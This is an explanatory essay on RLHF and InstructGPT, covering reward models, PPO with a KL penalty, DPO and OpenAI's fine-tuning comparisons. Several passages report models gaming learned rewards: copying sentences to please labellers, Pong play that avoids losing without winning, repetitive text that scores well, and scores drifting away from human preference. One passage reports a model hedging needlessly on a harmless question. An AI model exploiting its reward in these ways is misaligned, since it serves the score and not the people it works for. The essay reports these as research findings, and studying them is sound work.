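# RLHF and the Sources of ChatGPT's Gains: Fine-Tuning, Pretraining and Architecture

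## What could have made ChatGPT better than GPT-3?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI had published an earlier language model, GPT-3, in 2020, and ChatGPT seemed far better to many people who tried both. A common explanation is that the improvement came from the final part of training, above all from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to prefer. Nathan Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF "enabled the massive success" of ChatGPT's release. People who give this explanation usually add that the design of the neural network had not changed in any important way, so a better design cannot have been the reason.

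### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that the model produces all its text this way, one token at a time.

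GPT-3 and the model behind ChatGPT are both transformers (the T in GPT), a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A neural network is a long series of calculations with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. Self-attention layers compute how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mix in information accordingly. Dense layers then transform the result for each token separately. "Architecture" means the kinds of layer and how they connect, not the number of parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all with GPT-3's architecture.

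Pretraining, which in 2022 was by far the largest stage of training, turns a model's initially random weights into useful values. The training program takes a passage from a collection of web pages, books and code, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this across the whole collection, which for recent models is often 5 to 50 trillion tokens by Lambert's figures. The result is called a base model. Predicting such varied text well takes grammar, facts and some reasoning, so a base model has learned a great deal, but it has not yet been trained to respond to people.

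OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares how GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further, responded to a prompt asking for the moon landing to be explained to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced four more requests, for explanations of the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back for everyone to see. Jan Leike, who then headed OpenAI's research on making models do what people intend, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 predicts how the text would continue if it appeared on a random web page. GPT-3's response is a sensible prediction, because a page with one such request on it could well be a list of exercises.

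This further training is called post-training, meaning all training after pretraining. Lambert divides it by method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, shifts the model towards the kinds of answers people prefer. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces human judgement with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or a test is passed. It came into wide use only after ChatGPT's release. "Fine-tuning" is an older and looser term for such training, usually on far less data than pretraining. Because RLHF is only one kind of fine-tuning, evidence that fine-tuning helped does not by itself show that RLHF did.

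### Where an improvement can come from

One chatbot may be better than another because its makers changed the architecture. They may instead have kept the architecture and used more compute, the total amount of arithmetic that training takes, by building a larger network or training it for longer. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, according to Ouyang and colleagues, or about ten years on a machine doing a million billion operations a second. The makers may also have changed the pretraining data, using more text, cleaner text, or a different mixture, such as one with a larger share of computer code. Or they may have changed the post-training. Each of these changes produces a different set of weights.

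Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The best-known technique is few-shot prompting, where the user puts worked examples in the prompt so that the model continues the pattern. In the moon-landing case, a user could write two other requests, each followed by an explanation fit for a child, and then the request about the moon. An explanation would then be the most likely continuation. The product around the model can also improve without changes to the weights, for example through a chat window instead of a programmer's interface, a lower price, or a connection to a search engine.

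Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the "harness", the software around the model, lets it apply that knowledge. This is a useful summary, but it assumes that post-training does little more than provide access, which is disputed.

ChatGPT's gains over GPT-3 could have come from architecture, fine-tuning, pretraining scale or pretraining data. People often consider only the first two, but either of the last two could have contributed the most. A company can get a much better base model without changing the architecture by making the network bigger, training it longer or choosing better text. If OpenAI did any of this between 2020 and 2022, then even if the architecture was unchanged, it would not follow that fine-tuning produced the gains.

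### Three meanings of "gain"

"Better" is ambiguous too. It can refer to ability (what a model can do when someone prompts it as well as possible), usability (how reliably it does what an ordinary user plainly asks), or adoption (how many people use it).

Fine-tuning can make a model easier to use without increasing its ability. In a hypothetical case, a base model solves 80 of 100 arithmetic problems when the prompt contains five worked examples, but only 20 when the prompt contains just the problem. After fine-tuning, it solves 80 from the problem alone. Users see a fourfold improvement, although the model's ability on these problems, as defined above, is unchanged. If the fine-tuned model had solved 95, the extra 15 might be a gain in ability, provided that nobody could find a prompt that brought the base model up to 95 as well.

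Nobody can try every prompt, so any measurement of a base model's ability is a lower bound. A gain that looks like new ability may only mean that researchers tried too few prompts on the base model.

Lambert gives a real example of the gap from later models. The prompt is an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B correctly continues with George W. Bush, but then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models produced the fact, but a person would accept only Tülu 3's output as an answer.

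Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar distinction when discussing RLHF on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023. Fridman remarked that a little human guidance seemed to make the model much more awesome. Altman suggested that the model was perhaps just much easier to use, and that ease of use matters a lot "even if the base capability was there before".

Adoption depends less directly on the model's weights than either of the others. It also depends on price, publicity, the interface and whether people have to join a waiting list. A model can gain millions of users without any change to its parameters, so the number of users is poor evidence about training methods.

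### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The common explanation can mean two things, one a much stronger claim than the other. The strong claim is that RLHF created new abilities, so the model could do things that no prompt would have drawn from the base model. The weak claim is that fine-tuning made the base model's existing abilities usable, and that this needed no change of architecture. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show an ability it already has.

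OpenAI itself proposed the first half of the weak form ten months before ChatGPT appeared. It wrote that one way to think of its fine-tuning procedure was that it "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting alone. Its reason was that the procedure used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of pretraining, and so could teach the model little that was new by comparison. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a small amount of training on well-chosen material might teach the model what it had not learned from a mass of web text.

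Comparing ChatGPT with the GPT-3 of 2020 tests neither form, because too many things may have changed between them. A test of the strong form needs a single base model and a copy of it that has gone through RLHF. Both attempt tasks with checkable answers, and the base model gets the best prompts anyone can devise. If the base model does as well as the copy, RLHF elicited abilities it already had. If it does much worse, that is evidence of new ability, though a better prompt might still close the gap. And if the base model solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries while the copy solves it every time, whether the ability is new depends largely on how often a model must succeed to count as having it.

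The same pair of models can be used to test the weak form, but with plain requests and people judging the answers. Ouyang and colleagues made such a comparison between InstructGPT and a GPT-3 of equal size, which share an architecture and differ only in fine-tuning. Any improvement within such a pair came without a new architecture, which is all that the second half of the weak form requires. Measuring how much a new architecture could have added would require training networks of different designs on the same data with the same compute. Crediting RLHF in particular, rather than fine-tuning in general, needs a third model that has had only supervised fine-tuning.

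The weak form, that fine-tuning brought out what a base model had, could be true and still explain only part of what people noticed in 2022. The base model under ChatGPT may have been less limited than the one from 2020.

### Pretraining loss and compute-equivalent gain

Two measures help to keep the contributions apart. Pretraining loss tracks the base model alone. It is the average error of the model in predicting text that it has not seen, and lower is better. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, one looks up the probability that the model had given to it, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

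loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If each word in "I really like chocolate" is one token, a model might give "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", then give "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.05. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, about 2.00. A better model might assign 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, for a loss of about 1.54. Some authors instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. The perplexity is about 7.4 for the first model and 4.6 for the second. The first model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens each time.

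The same number measures compression. An ideal code uses few bits for tokens to which the model assigned high probability and many for tokens to which it assigned low probability, so the first model would need about 2.9 bits per token to store this sentence and the second about 2.2. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, strongly emphasizes this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a good compressor, or equivalently a good predictor, on a very large body of text.

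Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. This is its most useful property for explaining why ChatGPT was better than GPT-3. When the loss falls from one base model to the next, the improvement comes from some mixture of architecture, size, compute and data, not from RLHF on the finished model. The loss does not show how much each factor contributed. Raschka cautions that it does not measure success at tasks either. Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text.

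Compute-equivalent gain measures different kinds of improvement on one scale. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the effect of an improvement. Suppose a model trained with 100 units of compute scores 40 percent on a test, and 55 percent with a new technique. If a model without the technique would need an estimated 500 units to score 55 percent, the gain is 500 divided by 100, or 5. Often only a lower bound is available. For example, if an improved 100-unit model outscores a 700-unit model without the improvement, the gain is more than 7.

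Davidson and colleagues warn that a compute-equivalent gain applies only to the benchmark it was measured on. A technique with a gain of 5 on arithmetic may be worth less overall than five times the compute, because extra pretraining tends to help with nearly everything and the technique may help only with arithmetic. The measure can also become very large where extra compute helps little. If each tenfold increase in compute adds only one point to a score, a technique that adds five points has a compute-equivalent gain of 100,000. Such a number may reflect how poorly pretraining serves that task more than how much the technique taught the model. Following instructions may well be such a task, since a larger base model is mainly better at predicting web pages.

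## How does RLHF turn a text predictor into an assistant?

RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning that predates ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out, receives a number called a reward for how well it did, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. This works well when a formula can supply the reward, as the score does in a video game. It is much harder when the goal is a graceful backflip or a helpful answer, which people can judge but can't easily define. RLHF therefore learns the reward from people's judgements.

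### From backflips to instructions

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two one- or two-second clips of the program's behaviour and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip or steering the robot through one.

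People could not have scored everything the programs did, because practice on such tasks can run to thousands of hours. They judged less than 1 percent of it, and the network scored the rest. But the network was reliable only for behaviour similar to what it had learned from. In one test with simulated judgements, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The program playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and its rallies were very long.

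Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. In one task, labellers read four possible continuations of a passage from a book and picked the most cheerful. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred its continuations to those of the original model 88 percent of the time.

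Summarization went less well. After training on 60,000 choices by labellers, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the text, 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 percent of the time. The model had learned what the labellers rewarded, which wasn't quite what the researchers wanted. The researchers suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying, because that is a quick way to check that a summary is accurate.

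*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used larger models, built like GPT-3, and collected human judgements more carefully. The researchers gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 percent). People again preferred the best model's summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own, about 65 percent of the time after a correction for length.

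In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to many kinds of task instead of one. Most of their prompts came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. About 46 percent of these prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12 percent were open questions, 11 percent asked for ideas and only 8 percent were chat. The training had three steps.

### Step one: imitating written answers

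The first step was supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, each with an answer a contractor wrote. This works much like pretraining, except that the model now learns to predict these answers.

Contractors also wrote most of these prompts, 11,295 of the 12,725. OpenAI needed instructions to start from because customers didn't often type them to the ordinary GPT-3. Many prompts reused another prompt's instruction with different worked examples, so there were fewer distinct tasks than prompts.

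The supervised models made 16 passes through the contractors' answers. After the first pass, they were getting worse at predicting answers they had not seen, which would normally be a reason to stop training, but people's ratings of the models' own answers kept improving. So even at this stage, predicting what a contractor would write was a different skill from writing something people liked.

### Step two: learning a score from rankings

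For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked 4 to 9 answers, most of them written by the supervised models. A separate network, the reward model, learned to score answers in line with these rankings. It was a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a new last layer, which produced one number instead of a probability for each possible next token. Ouyang and colleagues used this size even when training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, because a larger reward model needed much more compute and was less stable to train.

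The gap between two scores determines how likely the reward model takes a person to be to prefer one answer to the other. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the gap z into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Christiano and colleagues, who used the same rule, compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in rating predicts who will win. Training the reward model means minimizing this loss:

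loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K, 2)) · E[ ln σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, and y_l is the other answer in the pair. The reward model, with weights θ, gives an answer y the score r_θ(x, y). K is the number of answers the contractor ranked, which form C(K, 2) = K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Dividing by C(K, 2) gives each prompt the same weight, however many answers it had. E is the average over the whole set of comparisons, and ln is the natural logarithm. Like pretraining loss, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, in this case the contractor's choice.

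Suppose a contractor ranks four answers in the order A, B, C, D, and the reward model currently scores them 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The answers form six pairs.

| Pair (preferred answer first) | Score gap | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| A, C | 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |
| A, D | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 |
| B, C | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| B, D | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| C, D | −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 |

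The average loss is 0.40. The reward model ranks C and D in the wrong order, and that pair adds the most to the loss, so it has the most influence on how the weights change. The change raises C's score relative to D's. Only the gaps between scores affect the loss, so adding 10 to all four scores would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the answers written by the contractors averaged 0.

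The six pairs come from one person's ranking of one set of answers, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, learning the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved this and saved compute.

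The scores reflect the tastes of a small group. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and chose them partly for how well they recognized sensitive content and how often they agreed with its researchers. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. OpenAI instructed the contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data.

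Contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. (A score gap of 1 gives the same percentage, but this is a coincidence.) Reward models correctly predicted 72 percent of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were in their training data, and 70 percent of those made by other contractors. A reward model therefore predicted a contractor's preferences about as well as another contractor would have.

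### Step three: practising against the score

The last step used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human judgements. The language model, which began as a copy of a supervised model, wrote answers to the prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In total, the language model wrote 256,000 answers, about eight for each prompt.

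The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). A policy chooses actions, and here the policy is the language model and the actions are tokens. In each round of PPO, the model writes a batch of answers (512 for InstructGPT). Another network, the value function, estimates the final reward from the prompt and the answer so far. PPO raises the probability of an answer's tokens if the answer does better than this estimate and lowers it if the answer does worse. The adjusted model then writes the next batch.

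"Proximal" refers to keeping each change to the model small. The answers in a batch become much poorer evidence about the model once it has changed a lot from the version that wrote them. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between each token's new probability and its probability when the model wrote the batch. With InstructGPT's setting of 0.2, training gains nothing by raising a successful token's probability above 1.2 times its old value, or by lowering an unsuccessful token's below 0.8 times. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which acting at random scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

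The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is:

objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β ln( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E_pretrain[ ln π_RL(x) ]

The weights of the language model being trained are φ, and π_RL(y|x) is the probability that this model gives to answer y after prompt x. π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model, whose weights stay fixed, gives to the same answer. The first E is an average over prompts and the answers that the model being trained writes to them. E_pretrain is an average over passages from GPT-3's pretraining text, and in that term x stands for a passage, not a prompt. β and γ set how much the second and third terms count. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

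The first term is the reward model's score. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty on an answer grows as the model becomes more likely to write it than the supervised model was. This restricts how far the model moves in total, in addition to PPO's limit on how far it moves in one round.

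The penalty can change which of two answers training reinforces. Suppose the model writes two answers to a prompt, each 100 tokens long. Answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.5. If the value function predicted 1.75, A did better than expected and B did worse, so without a penalty PPO would make A more likely and B less likely.

Now suppose A is full of phrases the model has come to overuse, so its tokens are typically 1.82 times as probable as they were under the supervised model. The natural logarithm of 1.82 is 0.6, which adds up to 60 over 100 tokens, and multiplying by β gives a penalty of 1.2. B's tokens are only about 1.105 times as probable as before, which gives 0.1 per token, 10 for the answer and a penalty of 0.2. After the penalties, A's reward is 0.8 and B's is 1.3. The value function is also trained on rewards that include the penalty, so its estimate might now be 1.05. PPO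 then makes B more likely and A less likely, although A still has the higher score from the reward model.

Without such a penalty, the model can learn to produce text that scores well but reads badly. Ziegler and colleagues removed it in a test where a program that detects positive reviews supplied the reward. The model's continuations of a love scene contained strings such as "easily easily easily". As Stiennon and colleagues gradually weakened the penalty, people judged the summaries to be better at first and then worse, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. But a very strong penalty keeps the model from learning much. People rated InstructGPT models poorly when β, the penalty's weight, was 0 or 2, and the best value was between 0.01 and 0.02.

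A coding error in Ziegler and colleagues' project showed how well the penalty keeps a model's language fluent, whatever the reward. The error reversed the reward, but it also changed the penalty in a way that kept the model close to natural text. The researchers had told labellers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the reversed reward trained the model overnight to write only sexually explicit text.

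The last term rewards the model for remaining good at predicting ordinary text. Ouyang and colleagues call the version with this term PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally means this version. Without the term, their models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. This is an example of an alignment tax, a loss of performance on some tasks caused by training a model to behave as people want. In experiments on the smallest model, giving the pretraining term enough weight removed the loss on two reading tests, but making the KL penalty 100 times stronger did not.

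For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, or about 0.1 and 1.6 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

### What scoring adds to imitation

Supervised fine-tuning can turn a text predictor into something that answers questions. After enough examples of requests followed by answers, an answer becomes the likely continuation of a request. The other two steps are needed because an assistant has to do more than this.

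Stiennon and colleagues give several reasons why imitation falls short. The loss doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. If the example answer has "Tuesday" and the model puts most of its probability on "Wednesday", the loss is the same as if it had put that probability on a harmless synonym. Training also makes the model imitate every example, including the careless ones. Finally, the model learns only from text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, so an early mistake can leave it continuing text unlike anything in its training data.

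Rankings show which faults people mind and which they overlook, which example answers do not. They also let people teach things they can recognize but could not produce, as with the backflip. After training on a limited number of human judgements, the reward model can score any number of new answers, but it cannot write them. It could be used to pick the best of many answers from the supervised model, as Stiennon and colleagues did in some tests, but the supervised model would have to generate all those answers every time.

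Reinforcement learning builds the preference into the language model itself. The model writes its own answers, with its characteristic mistakes, and learns from the score for each whole answer. Unlike examples, which show a model what to write, low scores on its own answers teach it what to stop writing.

In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to Reddit posters' own summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. But the supervised models learned from the summaries Reddit users wrote under their posts, while the feedback models learned from thousands of hours of judgements by paid, monitored labellers. The researchers could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality written summaries for comparison, so some of the apparent advantage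 of reinforcement learning may come from better data. Summary length also accounted for about a third of the difference between the two methods in the 6.7-billion-parameter models.

Scoring can also train unwanted behaviour into a model. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers edited a summary to make it better and shorter, other people preferred the new version 76 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much. When they asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. They suspected that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

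There is a formula for where this kind of training would end up if it ran to perfection. Ziegler and colleagues give it for the objective with the KL penalty and no pretraining term:

π_best(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) · e^( r(x, y) / β )

π_start is the model before reinforcement learning, and the symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only two answers are possible. The starting model gives A a probability of 80 percent and B 20 percent, and their scores are 1 and 2. With β at 1, the ideal result is 60 percent for A and 40 percent for B. With β at 0.5 it is 35 and 65. With InstructGPT's 0.02, the formula multiplies the odds in favour of B by e^50, and A all but disappears.

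By this formula, reinforcement learning can only reweight answers the starting model could already give, so an answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. But language models give almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, and a factor of e^50 can make an extremely rare answer the usual one. We therefore can't tell from the formula whether RLHF can create new abilities. Real training also stops short of the ideal, as Ziegler and colleagues found.

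### Preference training since InstructGPT

This kind of reinforcement learning is awkward to run because it uses four networks at once (the model in training, the fixed supervised model, the reward model and the value function) and the model in training must keep generating new answers throughout. *Foundations of Large Language Models* adds that a reliable reward model is hard to train, and that a poor one can greatly affect the result.

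Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut by turning the formula for the ideal result round. If a model is the ideal result for some reward, one can calculate that reward from how far the model has moved from its starting point. The language model can therefore serve as its own reward model, and people's comparisons can train it directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes this loss:

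loss = −E[ ln σ( β ln( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β ln( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

This is the reward model's loss with β ln(π / π_ref) in place of the score, where π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed copy of the starting model. At the start the two models are identical, so the gap between the two answers' scores is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the preferred answer's log probability by 5 and lowers the other's by 5, the gap becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1, which gives a preference of 73 percent and a loss of 0.31.

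In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarization and at answering single questions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable in training. But in its basic form DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. The model therefore gets no judgements on the new kinds of answer it starts to give as it changes, and a similar gap caused the Pong program's endless rallies.

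Lambert notes that people now use "RLHF" loosely for several overlapping methods, including DPO and its relatives, even though DPO involves no reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

The feedback can also come from an AI model. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes training an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. People wrote a short list of principles, and an AI model gave feedback based on them. The developers could change what counts as a good answer by editing the list instead of paying for new labels.

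## How much did fine-tuning improve GPT-3 with the base model held fixed?

Ouyang and colleagues ran the cleanest test from 2022, comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 at three sizes. At each size, the two models differ only in their fine-tuning.

### How OpenAI ran the comparison

The main measure was how often contractors preferred each model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which had learned only by imitating written answers. The researchers chose that model as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the models tested. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Contractors also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and noted faults such as invented facts.

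The researchers tested GPT-3 both with and without introductory text designed to make it follow instructions. Two of them each spent an hour looking for such text, including worked examples, and they put the better result in front of every test prompt. This few-shot-prompted GPT-3 is the fairer baseline, although a single introduction for all tasks, found in an hour, is probably much worse than the best prompt for each task.

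The set-up could have favoured InstructGPT in other ways, and the researchers checked two of them. Customers had written the main test prompts for early InstructGPT models, so the researchers also used prompts that customers had written for ordinary GPT-3, and got much the same results. The contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the training data, so the researchers hired a second group who had not, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first. But neither group had written the prompts, so both still had to guess what the customers wanted.

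### What people preferred

Contractors preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size in 85 ± 3 percent of cases, and to those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in 71 ± 4 percent. They also preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without the few-shot prompt.

InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more often, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and was less likely to miss the point of an instruction altogether. In closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, the answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time on these tasks, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. These figures pool all three model sizes, so they don't show how much the largest model improved.

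Some of the improvement carried over to tasks that were rare in the fine-tuning data, which was more than 96 percent English. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Another prompt contained a short program and asked about the purpose of a list in it. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, and InstructGPT gave a roughly correct explanation. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the difference. They add that GPT-3 does answer the program question in about half of its attempts, so fine-tuning made an existing ability more reliable in that case.

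InstructGPT could also be too compliant. When the prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

### Fine-tuning on the wrong tasks

Some fine-tuning helped less. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two public collections of standard language tasks with an instruction added to each. They used about 900,000 examples from each collection, roughly 70 times as many as the 13,000 written answers used to train their own supervised model.

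| 175-billion-parameter model | How often contractors preferred it to the supervised baseline |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 26.8 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 29.8 ± 2% |
| InstructGPT | 73.4 ± 2% |

In direct comparisons, InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and the T0 model 79 percent. On the 1-to-7 scale, the FLAN and T0 models scored about the same as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt.

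The researchers give two reasons. Public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Only about 18 percent of customers' prompts were of these kinds, and most asked for open-ended writing or ideas. The public collections also contain less varied requests. So the choice of examples mattered far more than their number, and InstructGPT may have been popular with contractors in large part because OpenAI trained it on the kinds of request its customers made.

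### How much each step contributed

*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) writes the result of post-training as a sum:

final score = base score + (supervised score − base score) + (final score − supervised score)

The first bracket is the gain from supervised fine-tuning and the second is the gain from reinforcement learning. Their sum is always correct, but the second bracket isolates reinforcement learning only if that training started from the supervised model that was tested. But InstructGPT used two different models. The one tested had made 16 passes through the written answers, while the one used to start reinforcement learning had made two, with some pretraining text mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues found that the choice of starting model made little difference to the final ratings, so the error is probably small.

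People liked the outputs of GPT-3 alone least. A few-shot prompt improved them, supervised fine-tuning did better than the prompt, and reinforcement learning did better still. To estimate the size of these steps, we can invert the reward model's formula, which converts a preference rate p into a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). People preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, a gap of 1.73, and to the prompted GPT-3 71 percent of the time, a gap of 0.90. By this measure, the prompt alone closed 0.84 of the 1.73 gap, or nearly half, without any training.

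The other half is harder to divide. InstructGPT was preferred to the supervised model 73.4 percent of the time, a gap of 1.01, which would put the supervised model slightly below the prompted GPT-3, although contractors ranked it above. Sampling error could explain this, but preferences also don't fit neatly on one scale. The same arithmetic predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87 percent of the time, but it won only 78 percent. Still, reinforcement learning seems to have added more than supervised fine-tuning did, once GPT-3 had a decent prompt.

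On other measures, the split between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning was very different. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, 25 percent of GPT-3's answers were automatically scored as both true and informative, compared with 27 percent for the supervised model and 69 percent for InstructGPT. Nearly all of the gain therefore came with reinforcement learning. However, the researchers later learned that automatic scoring exaggerated these gains, and by human ratings the improvement was "small but significant". In translation from French, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by about 5 points, and the later training recovered less than 2.

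InstructGPT is one recipe applied to one family of models. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) extends the fixed-base test to runs released by different groups, eight from one small starting model and ten from another. All used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the researchers tested them on a shared set of problems. Independent runs tended to improve on the same problems, but it was harder to predict which ones. Measures of how close the starting model already was to solving a problem, such as its success rate, captured only a minority of what was predictable.

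### Was RLHF worth more than a hundredfold increase in size?

Fine-tuning InstructGPT took little compute. Its two stages used 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days, together 1.78 percent of the 3,640 used in pretraining, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure of less than 2 percent. Most of this compute probably went to preserving abilities the model already had. During reinforcement learning, the second stage, the model processed eight passages of pretraining text for every answer it wrote, or about 2 million passages. If each passage was 2,048 tokens long, the model's maximum, they totaled about 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4 percent of the 300 billion in GPT-3's pretraining. Processing them would have taken about 50 of the 60 petaflop/s-days. Davidson and colleagues leave this text out of their estimate, which may be why they put the whole procedure at only 0.31 percent of pretraining compute.

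Ouyang and colleagues conclude that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did, and that further work of this kind was a better investment than larger models, at least for their customers' tasks. They base this on contractors preferring the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The claim holds for people's preferences on these prompts, but on most of the standard tests in the same paper, increasing model size raised scores far more than RLHF did.

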